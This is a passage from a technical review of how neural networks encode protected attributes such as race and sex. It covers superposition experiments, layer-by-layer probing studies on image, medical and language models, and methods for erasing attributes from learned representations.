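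One of their experiments used 12 artificial features modelled on the months of the year, with neighbouring months tending to occur together. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, as a purely linear network would. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposed pairs instead, and with 12, each feature had its own dimension. The data were the same throughout, so correlation alone does not determine the arrangement.

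They then used real text, with each input recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. A linear decoder recovered the twelve month names with 98% of their variance explained, although none of the months was orthogonal to the others. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its output was about 0.2 instead of 1. Overlap with "December" and other related words raised that output, and this interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Christmas". In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition, where a word counted if at least half of its variance was explained.

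If a network stored sex and a disease in this way, the overlap between the two would contain part of the network's evidence for the disease. An edit that removed the overlap would remove that evidence, even if it left the disease's own direction in place.

### Adding data about a feature

The amount of data also affects the geometry. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) define a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and that of any other feature. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, with only four numbers to carry information from layer to layer. The training data came from three random generators that each produced four distinct sequences, which gave 12 features in four dimensions.

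One of the three generators supplied less data than the other two. Li and colleagues varied how much less, with ten training runs at each setting. When this generator's share of the data was smallest, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the other features' average of about 0.8. That is still far above 0.43, the level the Welch bound requires at least one pair of features to reach, so training did not find the most even arrangement.

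They then trained language models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum with a lot of toxic content. Adding 10% 4chan data raised the untreated model's toxicity score on one benchmark from 41.4 to 49.5 out of 100. But after a weak push away from toxicity along directions found by probes, the same model scored 16.3, compared with 36.3 for the model trained on clean text. The advantage shrank when the share of 4chan data rose above 10%. Linear probes also detected toxicity somewhat better in a model trained with 25% 4chan data. However, probe accuracy is not the cosine measure, so the link between lower entanglement and easier removal is plausible but not demonstrated. Li and colleagues did not test whether adding scans from an under-represented group would similarly make that group's attribute easier to isolate.

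### Two features on one line

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied feature removal in an autoencoder whose hidden layer, h, represents sixteen features in four dimensions. Each feature is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others, with a value between 0.2 and 1. The encoder, which computes h, and the decoder, which rebuilds the input from h, have separate weights. In the main experiments, the team set the encoder directions of two features, A and B, to be exact opposites and froze the encoder while training the decoder. A can stand for a feature the task needs, and B for the one to be removed.

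The table gives averages over 30 networks. The AUROC is for detecting B from its own output, and the errors are mean squared errors.

| Intervention | B's AUROC | A's error | Error on all outputs except B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
| Remove B's direction from h | 0.499 | 0.0457 | 0.0276 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 | 0.0270 |
| Divide B's output by 17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |
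| Train the decoder to suppress B | 0.504 | 0.0203 | 0.0228 |

Removing B's direction reduces detection of B to chance, but it also more than doubles A's error, because A lies on the same line. An output of always zero would have an expected error of about 0.041, so A's output has become useless. Retraining the decoder could not repair it, because h no longer depends on A. LEACE, which ignores other features, damages A's output almost as much, even though A and B are independent.

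### The price of keeping A exactly

If the two directions are close to the same line but not quite on it, a linear map can erase B and keep A exactly, though at a price. Let u and v be the directions of A and B, scaled to length 1, and let ρ = u·v be the cosine of the angle between them. The map P must satisfy Pu = u and Pv = 0. Split u into a part along v and a part at right angles to it:

u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) s,

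where s has length 1 and is perpendicular to v. Now apply P to both sides. The left side stays u and the term in v vanishes, which leaves u = √(1 − ρ²) Ps, or

Ps = u / √(1 − ρ²).

P has stretched s, a vector of length 1, to a length of 1/√(1 − ρ²). Any linear map that erases B and keeps A exactly must therefore amplify some direction by at least this factor. Samanta and colleagues also prove that the bound is attainable. One map that attains it is

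Ph = h − v [(v − ρu)·h] / (1 − ρ²),

which leaves everything perpendicular to both u and v unchanged.

The factor is only 1.15 at ρ = 0.5, but about 2.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 at ρ = 0.99. Noise and any other features along s grow by the same factor, so their variance rises about fivefold at ρ = 0.9 and fiftyfold at ρ = 0.99. When ρ is 1 or −1, u and v lie on the same line, so erasing one erases the other.

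Accepting a small error in A does not help much if the map cannot amplify. At ρ = 0.99, a linear map that erases B completely without lengthening any vector must shift u by at least 86% of u's length.

The bound depends on the angle between the directions and not on β, so it applies even when the attribute and the task are independent. Correlation in the data can add the conflicts described earlier. However, the bound covers only linear maps, and a non-linear readout can treat the two ends of a line differently.

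### Hiding B at the readout

To suppress B without editing h, Samanta and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and trained the decoder with an extra penalty on the square of B's output. B's AUROC fell to 0.504, and A's error did not change. The penalty could not affect A or any other output, because the encoder was frozen and each output has its own weights and bias.

B was still present in h, and a linear probe could detect it with an AUROC of 0.867. The decoder computes a score for B, adds a bias and applies the ReLU. Training had made almost every total negative, so the output was almost always zero. Restoring only the bias to its value before suppression brought the output's AUROC back to 0.820. In a separate set of 100 networks, the same change raised the AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. The restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B, with a false-positive rate of about 1%.

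The recovery is partial because A and B are opposites and h depends only on the difference between their values. For example, an input with A at 0.3 and no B produces the same h as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3. The recovery also requires a saved copy of the old bias, so it is more a diagnostic test than a practical attack. Still, anyone who inspected only the outputs of these networks would have concluded that B was gone.

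A larger output is not enough to show recovery, either. When the team replaced the ReLU on B's output with an absolute value, the output rose, but its AUROC was 0.16, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Inputs that contained only A now produced larger values than inputs that contained only B.

Bias restoration worked about as well when A and B started at right angles, with an AUROC of 0.811. A readout can therefore hide a feature whether or not that feature shares a line with another. But sharing a line does affect how much removing B from h damages A.

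The result also depends on the architecture. In networks with a second trainable layer, restoring the bias brought B's AUROC only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression, because the intermediate layer had changed as well. With GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, suppression made B's output about twenty times smaller, but its AUROC, which depends only on ranking, was still 0.851 without any repair.

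### Training the encoder as well

When the encoder trained at the same rate as the decoder, B largely disappeared from h. The length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.501, and the linear probe fell to 0.511. Some trace of B remained, because a more flexible probe, made of many small decision trees, still reached 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. That trace was fragile, since adding noise at 10% of the original scale of h reduced the flexible probe's score to 0.502.

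B's direction shrank even without the penalty on B's output. When the team started from the suppressed networks and trained only the other 15 outputs, the direction's length fell to 0.0025. When they repeated this with B set to zero in every input, the length stayed at 0.2. When they trained only B's own output, with its penalty, the length was 0.176.

Samanta and colleagues explain this with a short theorem. B is independent of the other features, so whatever it adds to their outputs is noise. If the rest of the network is held fixed, the extra error is proportional to the variance of B and to the square of B's contribution, and training reduces that error by shrinking the contribution. The argument depends on independence. When features are correlated, as race and effusion are in CheXpert, training the other outputs could preserve part of B because B helps to predict them.

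### How often opposed pairs arise

The researchers had placed A and B on the same line by hand, so they also checked how often training produces this arrangement on its own. They ran 1,200 autoencoders with trainable encoders, varying the number of dimensions, the frequency of the features and how often A and B occurred together. To reduce co-occurrence, they removed A or B at random from some or all of the inputs that contained both. They counted A and B as opposed if the cosine between them was below −0.9.

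Without this removal, the pair ended up opposed in 13 of 240 runs. The count rose with each increase in removal and reached 116 of 240 when A and B never occurred together. This agrees with what Elhage and colleagues found for features that exclude each other. But part of the rise may be because removing features also makes them rarer. If A and B are each present in half of the inputs at first, the strongest setting reduces that to 37.5%.

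Tools that search for features can also give misleading results on opposed pairs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model in which two pairs had cosines of about −0.9998. In a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites h as a combination of entries from a large dictionary, a single entry matched both members of a pair almost perfectly but became active for only one of them.

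Samanta and colleagues also found weaker recovery in 30 networks that learned their own geometry, with no directions fixed. B's AUROC was 0.795 before suppression, fell to 0.540 after it, and rose to 0.658 after they restored the bias.

### From artificial features to race and sex

These experiments can establish mechanisms because the researchers know every feature and can change one condition at a time. They show that independent features can share a line, that a linear edit then damages both, and that a feature can remain in h when the output shows no sign of it. However, the features are random numbers, generated sequences, words and toxicity rather than real protected attributes, so applying the results to race or sex is an inference.

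That inference is stronger for racial categories than for an attribute and a disease. Many datasets record each person under a single racial category, and these networks tended to place mutually exclusive features in opposition. An attribute and a disease can occur together and are often correlated, and a binary attribute such as sex is far more common than the features in the main suppression experiments. An X-ray network also has many more dimensions than these networks, and how many features share them is unknown.

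Large language models provide some evidence that overlap has similar effects outside toy networks. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied the vectors that represent individual words at the input of these models. They found directions for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly, by averaging the differences between the vectors of paired antonyms. They then moved a word's vector along one scale and asked the model to judge the word on the others. Moving "winter" toward beautiful also made the model more likely to call it kind. This side effect was larger for pairs of scales whose directions had a higher cosine. In the smallest model, it reached about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs.

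The overlaps, measured as cosines between scales, had a correlation of 0.76 with the correlations in a survey of human ratings. When Kozlowski and colleagues used a whitening step to reduce the overlaps, the vectors' agreement with human ratings fell by about 20%. These results concern associations between words rather than decisions about people. If the same relationship holds for protected attributes, the cosine between an attribute's direction and a task feature's direction would give a rough forecast of the damage from an edit, but in a real network researchers would first have to estimate both directions.

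## Probing studies of where attributes sit, layer by layer

To find out where a real network stores an attribute, researchers usually probe it one layer at a time. They record the hidden activations h at several layers for the same inputs and train a separate probe on each layer's activations. If the fourth layer's probe predicts sex well and the tenth layer's probe predicts it badly, the layers in between have removed the information or made it harder for a probe to extract.

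Scores sometimes rise with depth instead. A higher score in a later layer means that information about the attribute has become easier for that kind of probe to use, so a different kind of probe may give different results on the same layers. The network cannot have gained information about the attribute, because it computes each layer from the one before, and no calculation on h can add information about Z that h lacks (the data processing inequality).

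### Shapes, colours and faces

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks on pictures whose features they controlled. In one dataset, each picture showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and the three features varied independently. They trained each network to classify just one feature, then trained linear probes for all three on its upper layers and on those of untrained networks with random weights.

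Probes could read every feature from the untrained networks, colour most easily, then shape, then texture. A second dataset contained large letters made of small copies of another letter. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, identified either letter more than 60% of the time, against 4.3% by chance. A probe can therefore succeed on a trained network without reading anything the network learned in training.

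Training raised the scores for the feature the network had to name, unless they were already perfect. It lowered the scores for the other features below their untrained level, but they stayed above chance, so the networks had only partly suppressed those features. Scores for these irrelevant features fell from layer to layer in both the trained networks and the untrained AlexNet, so the evidence of suppression is the gap between trained and untrained networks at the same layer.

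Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify one feature and varied how often a second feature matched it. The networks suppressed the second feature by about the same amount until the match reached 90%. At 90%, probes decoded it slightly better than in an untrained network. When two features each predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured the one that was easier to decode before training, and sometimes suppressed the other.

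In another experiment, a small network could follow either an easy rule or a hard one that required an exclusive-or. The network relied more on the easy rule even when that rule matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard rule matched it 90% of the time. These experiments did not involve people, but if sex is easier to extract from a medical image than a subtle sign of disease, a diagnostic network could rely on sex for the same reason.

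In *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019) had studied three real attributes a year earlier: sex, age and yaw (the angle by which the head turns left or right). They used two networks trained only to identify people from pictures of their faces. For each layer, they trained another network to estimate a lower bound on the mutual information between h and an attribute, a quantity they call expressivity.

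In the shallow and middle layers, sex, age and yaw scored high and identity scored lowest. In the final layer, identity and age scored high, while sex and yaw fell to their lowest values. The final-layer scores for sex, age and yaw peaked within the first 25,000 training steps in one network and 40,000 in the other. The yaw score then declined rapidly, and the sex and age scores declined slightly.

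Dhar and colleagues checked the yaw results in one network against a simple linear predictor:

| Layer | Expressivity of yaw | Error of linear predictor (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier convolutional layer | 1.36 | 11.42 |
| Later convolutional layer | 1.48 | 8.64 |
| Last pooling layer | 1.23 | 11.57 |
| Final layer | 0.59 | 11.65 |

Yaw is most readable in the later convolutional layer by both measures. From there to the final layer, expressivity halves but the linear error barely changes, so the final layer mostly removed information that the linear predictor had not been using.

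The convolutional scores come from small random samples of each layer (11 of 1,024 channels and 42 of 2,048), so they may understate how much attribute information those layers contain. Age may have scored high for reasons unrelated to recognition. Most of the photographs date from a short period, so a person's age in them can help identify that person, and another network had estimated the ages from the faces.

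### Neural collapse

Training a classifier can reduce variation it does not need, even when the training is not designed to remove it. An extreme form of this, neural collapse, appears when training continues after the classifier has stopped making errors on its training data. In the last hidden layer, the representations of all training examples in a class converge on their average. The class averages become equally far from the overall mean, and the angles between them, measured from that mean, become as large as possible.

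Complete collapse would eliminate conditional leakage on the training data, because h would depend only on the label. A probe could then predict Z from h no better than from the label alone.

In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) looked for the same pattern at earlier layers. They trained three network designs on five standard image collections, including handwritten digits, clothing and house numbers. The spread within classes fell steadily through the shallower layers and then levelled off, while the class averages kept moving apart up to the last layer. The exception was CIFAR100, which has 100 classes of everyday objects and where training did not significantly reduce the spread within classes.

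In most of these networks, then, the compression happened early. But the measure of spread does not cover everything that varies within a class. With Σ_W for the average covariance within classes, Σ_B for the covariance of the C class averages, and ⁺ for a pseudoinverse, it is

Tr(Σ_B⁺ Σ_W) / C.

The pseudoinverse is zero in every direction perpendicular to the differences between class averages, so the formula ignores variation in those directions. A network could store sex there in every layer, where any linear probe would find it, without changing the measure. Parker and colleagues also used only training images, and classes may be less compact on new ones.

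### Race and sex in chest X-ray networks

The study by Glocker and colleagues is one of the most informative about protected attributes because it includes control networks. Their CheXpert sample has 127,118 scans of 42,884 patients, and their MIMIC-CXR sample has 183,207 scans of 43,209 patients. More than three quarters of the scans in each sample come from White patients. Each patient's scans appear in only one of the training, validation and test sets. Each network detects 14 conditions from one shared hidden layer, and the analysis focuses on two labels, "pleural effusion" and "no finding".

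Before probing, they compared the networks' decisions across groups, using a threshold that gave a 20% false-positive rate over all patients. In CheXpert, the rate for Black patients was about 3 points higher for "no finding" and 4 points lower for effusion. Differences in age and disease rates between the groups could explain some of this, so the team drew new test sets that were balanced by race and removed those differences. The gap for "no finding" disappeared, but the gap for effusion remained, and the network was worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. It was therefore reasonable to ask whether the network was using race.

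The probe is a new readout trained to predict race from the last hidden layer. The table gives its AUROC on CheXpert for distinguishing each racial group from the other two, for each of four networks.

| What the frozen network was trained on | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
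| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

An ImageNet network that had never processed an X-ray supported race prediction as well as the disease detector did. So did a disease detector trained on a single racial group, which had no differences between groups to learn from. A network with random weights preserved a good part of the signal. For sex, the AUROC was above 0.90 with the ImageNet network, the full disease detector and a detector trained only on men. The AUROC of 0.78 for race is therefore not evidence that learning to detect disease created or strengthened a representation of race.

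It shows that the last hidden layer kept information beyond the diagnoses, because Gichoya and colleagues found that the diagnostic labels alone predict race much less well.

Glocker and colleagues then trained a multitask network to predict disease, race and sex from one hidden layer. If race or sex helped to detect disease, this training might be expected to improve detection, but the AUROC for effusion in CheXpert was 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the ordinary disease network. This result alone is not conclusive, because a disease network that already represented race and sex strongly would gain nothing from being trained on them. But such a network, when probed for race and sex, should have done nearly as well as the multitask one. The multitask network's AUROC was instead higher by about 0.17 for race and 0.07 for sex.

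Finally, they examined the principal components of the hidden layer. The first principal component is the direction along which the points vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. In the disease network, the first component separated patients with different disease labels. Age formed a visible pattern in the first four components, with younger patients grouped near "no finding", but sex and race did not. In the multitask network, the first component mainly reflected sex, disease was clearest in the second, and race appeared mostly in the third and fourth.

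They read this as a sign that the features for disease, sex and race are largely unrelated at the output, an arrangement they call shared features with separate readouts. The evidence is that each attribute appeared mainly in its own components, and that only one of the statistical comparisons between racial groups and between the sexes found a significant difference in the component that mostly encoded disease. These checks could still miss a smaller association. The right angles between the components are not evidence, because principal components are at right angles by construction. In both networks, the effusion scores of Black patients were shifted slightly, for unknown reasons.

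### Newer medical models

In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) probed six more recent models. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together so that an X-ray and its written report receive similar vectors. On scans from MIMIC-CXR, a small non-linear probe predicted sex with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.97, age between 0.77 and 0.84, and race between 0.67 and 0.80.

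Linear probes were far less consistent. For race, they ranged from 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.82. In MedCLIP, the linear probe reached only 0.59 for sex, while the non-linear probe reached 0.94. An audit using only linear probes would have found little information about sex in that model.

Plots of the first two principal components showed no clear pattern for any attribute, even where probes predicted sex almost perfectly. An attribute can therefore be easy to predict and still account for little of the overall variation, which weakens the inference from the missing patterns in Glocker and colleagues' disease network. Sourget and colleagues also compared the average vectors of different groups and found small differences spread over many dimensions. They suggest that mitigation may therefore have to change the whole representation, not just a few of its entries.

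Attributes are also readable from other general-purpose models and other kinds of image. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports linear probes on CheXpert that predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.89 from one model, 0.98 from another and 1.00 from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. The AUROCs for race were 0.68, 0.76 and 0.78, respectively. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) covers 1.3 million microscope slides of tissue from 25 organs. The average AUROC was 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for self-reported race. Comparing only slides with similar diagnostic text reduced the scores modestly, so differences in diagnosis explain only part of the signal.

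### Why middle layers might keep attributes mixed with the task

The medical studies by Glocker, Sourget and their colleagues examined only the end of each network, so they cannot show what happens in the middle layers. Results from the face networks suggest that attributes remain easy to read through the middle layers and become harder to read towards the output. Several explanations are possible, and some have better evidence than others.

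The loss is computed only at the output, so training changes a middle layer only through that layer's effect on the final prediction. If the readout ignores an attribute, the attribute causes no error, and the loss creates no pressure to remove it. This explanation is incomplete, because Hermann and Lampinen found that training pushed irrelevant features below their untrained level. One possible reason, based on the small autoencoders in the previous section, is that an irrelevant feature adds noise when it leaks into other outputs, so training reduces the leak. An added loss can also reorganise h, as in the multitask network, where sex moved into the largest component once the network was trained to predict it. But none of these experiments compared a loss at the output with a loss at a middle layer.

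Both kinds of feature come from the same lower-level inputs. Edges, textures and contrasts can help reveal a person's sex as well as a disease. The control networks give fairly direct evidence for this. Features learned from everyday photographs supported race prediction as well as features learned from disease labels did, and random features supported it to some extent. But this shows only that general image features are enough for both tasks. To show that particular middle-layer units serve both tasks in a trained disease network, researchers would have to ablate those units and measure the damage to each task.

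The experiments on small networks show that superposition makes features overlap when a layer has limited space, but the probing studies do not test this. Hermann and Lampinen reduced two of AlexNet's late layers to 95 or 29 units, depending on the dataset, and left the effect of width to later work.

**Late layers compress variation within a class.** On this account, attributes fade only because later layers remove what the task does not need, and the middle layers are not unusual. Of the four explanations, this one has the most direct evidence. Networks trained on shapes and colours suppressed irrelevant features relative to untrained networks at the same layer, and the face networks lost information about yaw and sex in the final layer as training continued. The evidence that compression happens late is weaker, because Parker and colleagues found most of the reduction they measured in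 the shallower layers.

These studies measure how readable an attribute is, not how entangled it is with task features. Probes can score high in the middle layers even if the attribute and task features are geometrically completely separate there.

### Evidence against a mixed middle

*BIASMAP* (Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues, 2025) measured overlap in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found the least in the middle of the network. Stable Diffusion generates an image from random noise, guided by a text prompt. Its main component is a U-Net, a network whose first half shrinks the image grid in stages to a narrow bottleneck and whose second half enlarges it again. At each stage, the model computes how strongly each part of the image responds to each word in the prompt.

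Chakraborty and colleagues mapped these responses for the name of a profession and for the word "gender". They kept the pixels with the strongest response to each and divided the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one. This ratio is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no pixels. In the first block, it was 0.46 for nurses and 0.48 for firefighters. Across the five professions they examined block by block, it fell to 0.36–0.39 in the next block and 0.15–0.19 at the bottleneck. It then rose through the second half of the network, reaching 0.44 for nurses and 0.47 for firefighters in the last block.

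The bottleneck values may show no association. Chakraborty and colleagues set the threshold in their mitigation method to keep the top 30% of pixels. If the same threshold applies here, two independently placed sets of pixels would share 9% of the image and together cover 51%, giving an overlap of 0.18.

This result contradicts any general rule that attributes and task features are most mixed in the middle of a network. But it concerns locations in the image, not directions in h. The pixels of a face can respond strongly to both "nurse" and "gender" even when the network represents the two along perpendicular directions. The grid also becomes coarser towards the bottleneck, so differences between blocks could reflect resolution as well as depth.

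Other recent studies locate attributes or bias at different depths, partly because they measure different things:

- **Bias in the answers.** Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, asked models that process both images and text which gender or race is better at a job, and counted answers such as "both" or "equal" as fair. Reading out an answer at each of the last ten layers, they found that fairness fluctuated, peaked before the last layer and then dropped suddenly. An equal answer at some layer does not mean that the layer lacks information about gender.
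- **Sensitivity to the input.** Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026), in *FairLint-DL*, trained a network with five hidden layers to predict income on the Adult dataset, with age, race, sex and country of origin among its inputs. For people whose prediction depended on these attributes, they computed how strongly each layer's activations responded to changes in the input. The second layer was the most sensitive. The measure covers the response to all inputs, so it does not isolate the protected ones.
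- **Neurons selected for control.** *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for neurons that affect whether a language model writes in masculine, feminine or neutral forms. In Llama 3.1, on one dataset, most of them were in the first layer and the last few.

None of these quantities can be converted into another. A layer can have a high probe score, little spatial overlap and fair answers at the same time. A direct test of the claim about middle layers would estimate the directions of an attribute and a task feature at every layer of one network and compare the angles between them across layers. None of the studies above did this for a protected attribute and a diagnosis.

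### What a probe score leaves open

Even a perfect probe would show only where an attribute can be read, not whether the network's decision depends on it. The network's outputs can provide evidence of that dependence. Sourget and colleagues found that five of their six models detected pneumothorax better in images with a chest drain than in images without one, which suggests that those five were relying on the drain, a treatment for pneumothorax, as a sign of the disease.

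Conversely, a model can encode an attribute that has no measurable effect on its output. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, rewrote requests for emails and job applications in styles that linguists associate with women or with men. Hedges, tag questions and "we" in place of "I" led to plainer and less formal replies. Signing the request with a man's or a woman's name made no difference, even though the names and the styles were encoded in the same part of the representation. However, they appear to have measured outputs on GPT-4, while they examined the internal layers of a much smaller Llama model, so the two findings may not describe the same network.

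The strength of encoding is no better a guide to harm. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* also tested whether patients whose age, race or sex was more strongly encoded were more vulnerable to privacy leakage. On CheXpert, all 72 correlations were close to zero (at most 0.035 in absolute value). On a second X-ray collection, the few exceptions linked stronger encoding of age to less leakage.

A probe also cannot show whether an attribute that does affect a prediction is a statistical proxy for the disease or shares a direction with it. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, tried to distinguish these cases in six general-purpose models for retinal photographs and chest X-rays, mainly at about two thirds of each model's depth. Sharma removed the age and sex directions from h and trained a new linear classifier for the disease. Its AUROC fell by 0.008 to 0.090 in all 12 combinations of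 model and disease dataset.

Sharma then repeated the test on pairs of one sick and one healthy patient of the same sex, no more than two years apart in age. Age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis in these pairs, so a classifier gains nothing from using them as proxies. If removing the age and sex directions still hurts performance, those directions must also contain part of the disease signal. Any removal causes some loss, so Sharma subtracted the average loss from removing directions built on randomly reassigned ages and sexes. The remaining loss never exceeded 0.005, which Sharma considers the smallest effect the test can detect. One glaucoma dataset had only 79 usable pairs, so Sharma matched its patients by age alone.

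The losses on unmatched patients therefore appear to come from correlations in the data, with no sign of geometric entanglement at that depth. But the test can miss a substantial overlap. When Sharma added disease signal along the age direction in one retinal model, the loss on all patients grew from 0.022 to 0.081. After matching and subtraction, only 0.004 of that loss remained, below the test's threshold.

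## Experiments that erase an attribute from finished representations

Sharma's test on retinal and X-ray models follows the design of most work on erasure. Researchers freeze a trained network and record a representation h for every input, usually from the last hidden layer. On part of the data, they fit an eraser, a function r that edits h. They then train new predictors on r(h), one for the attribute Z and one for the task label Y, and score them on held-out inputs. The score for Z measures leakage, and the score for Y measures utility. Some erasers use only Z during fitting, while supervised erasers also use Y.

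Two text datasets recur in these experiments. Bias in Bios holds about 400,000 biographies from the web, each labeled with one of 28 professions (Y) and a binary gender (Z). About 54% describe men, so always predicting "male" achieves that accuracy, and leakage cannot usefully fall below it. DIAL holds tweets, and one of its tasks is to classify them as happy or sad. Its "race" label is a proxy based on dialect, recording whether a tweet is in African-American or Standard American English.

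### Projecting out one classifier after another

Iterative nullspace projection, from 2020, was an early eraser for finished representations. Holstege and colleagues describe a loop of two steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z from h, and call its weights w.
2. Remove the part of every h that lies along w, by replacing h with h − w(w·h)/|w|².

The loop stops when a newly trained linear classifier can no longer predict Z.

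The two-entry example used earlier for LEACE shows why one pass is often not enough. In that example, h₁ and Z are independent and each equal to +1 or −1, and h₂ = h₁ + Z. The best linear classifier computes h₂ − h₁, which is exactly Z. Removing that direction turns both entries into h₁ + Z/2, which still predicts Z with an AUROC of 0.75. A second pass removes the one remaining direction, which erases h₁ along with Z, whereas LEACE kept h₁ in full.

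The loop uses more projections than necessary here because it removes the direction of the classifier's weights rather than the difference between the group means. By the equal-means theorem, removing the mean difference is enough to prevent every linear predictor from recovering the attribute, and for a binary attribute this takes one projection.

### Erasers that differ only before retraining

LEACE and SPLINCE are also projections that remove the mean difference. SPLINCE, by Holstege and colleagues, leaves the covariance between h and Y unchanged. Both erasers map any two points that differ only along c, the covariance of h with Z, to a single point, and they differ only in where that point lies.

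Holstege and colleagues prove that this difference often has no effect. Let P and Q be two projections that collapse the same line. Two points that P merges differ only along that line, so Q merges them too. Each output therefore determines the other through an invertible linear map, and for any weights on P's output, some weights on Q's output give identical scores. If the training loss has a single minimum and no penalty on the size of the weights, the two retrained models make the same predictions. The linear information about Y that an eraser destroys depends only on the line it collapses. On chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that retrained linear predictors differed by at most 0.009 in AUROC between SPLINCE and LEACE, even with a penalty on the weights.

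The choice of eraser can matter when the penalty is stronger. A penalty favours small weights, so the readout makes less use of a task direction that the eraser has shrunk. Holstege and colleagues trained the language model BERT to recognise biographies of professors, using samples in which the correlation between being a professor and being male varied. They erased gender, retrained a penalised readout and tested it on biographies where the two were uncorrelated. As the training correlation grew, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed LEACE, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy on the worst combination of profession and gender. They saw the same pattern when they erased the language of a comment and predicted whether it was toxic.

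### What non-linear predictors still find

Groups with equal means can still differ in spread, as the earlier example with h² showed. A small neural network can detect such differences by computing squares and products of the representation's entries.

He and colleagues tested LEACE on celebrity photographs, using 85 pairs of attributes and four image networks. After erasure, linear probes trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser always scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. On new people, linear probes averaged 0.54 to 0.55, because the sample means only estimate the true ones. Small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90, so the attribute was still easy to recover.

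### Matching whole distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, replace equal means with a stricter target, equal distributions. Their eraser is still a projection, but it keeps only r dimensions of h, and training chooses which ones. It minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups, a distance between distributions:

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)].

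Here a and a′ are random members of one group, and b and b′ are random members of the other. The function k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/2σ²) is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. If the groups have the same distribution, pairs across groups are on average as similar as pairs within them, so the distance is zero. With this k, the distance is zero only when the distributions are the same.

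The method worked better when Saillenfest and Lemberger applied a version of LEACE first, because the distance does not enforce equal means directly. The table gives their results with this step on frozen BERT representations of Bias in Bios. FaRM and KRaM are earlier erasers that use neural networks.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 80.0 |
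| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1 | 54.1 |

Making gender nearly unpredictable from BERT's 768-dimensional representation required discarding more than 600 dimensions, which lowered profession accuracy by over 14 points. Classifiers trained on the erased representations were also fairer. With 250 dimensions kept, the typical gap between men and women in how often their profession was correctly recognised fell from 0.156 to 0.106, and the correlation between that gap and the share of women in a profession fell from 0.84 to 0.13.

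Results on other data were mixed. On word vectors, the method cut the accuracy of predicting a word's gender association from 100% to 52%, while the vectors' agreement with human similarity ratings fell only from 0.70 to 0.64. On DIAL, keeping 15 dimensions lowered race accuracy from 88.0% to 57.2% and sentiment accuracy from 75.8% to 70.2%. FaRM and KRaM did better on both measures, with 53.7% for race and 73.9% for sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute the difference to the limits of a linear projection when the network encodes the attribute non-linearly.

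### Obliviator

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, drop the restriction to projections. Their eraser, Obliviator, uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up squared covariances between smooth functions of one variable and smooth functions of another. With a suitable choice of functions, it is zero only when the two variables are independent. Obliviator alternates between two steps:

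1. Train a small neural network whose output r has low HSIC with Z but high HSIC with the original h, with the previous round's output and, in the supervised version, with Y.
2. Among smooth functions of r that have no covariance with Z, keep those that covary most with the quantities to preserve. Their values become the input to the next round.

The repeated rounds are necessary, because when Akbari and colleagues trained a single network on the same objective, with one or four hidden layers, leakage stopped falling before it reached chance. Even with repeated rounds, the last traces of the attribute took the longest to remove. On BERT, the unsupervised version took 22 seconds to lower the accuracy of gender prediction from 99.4% to 70%, and 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to chance.

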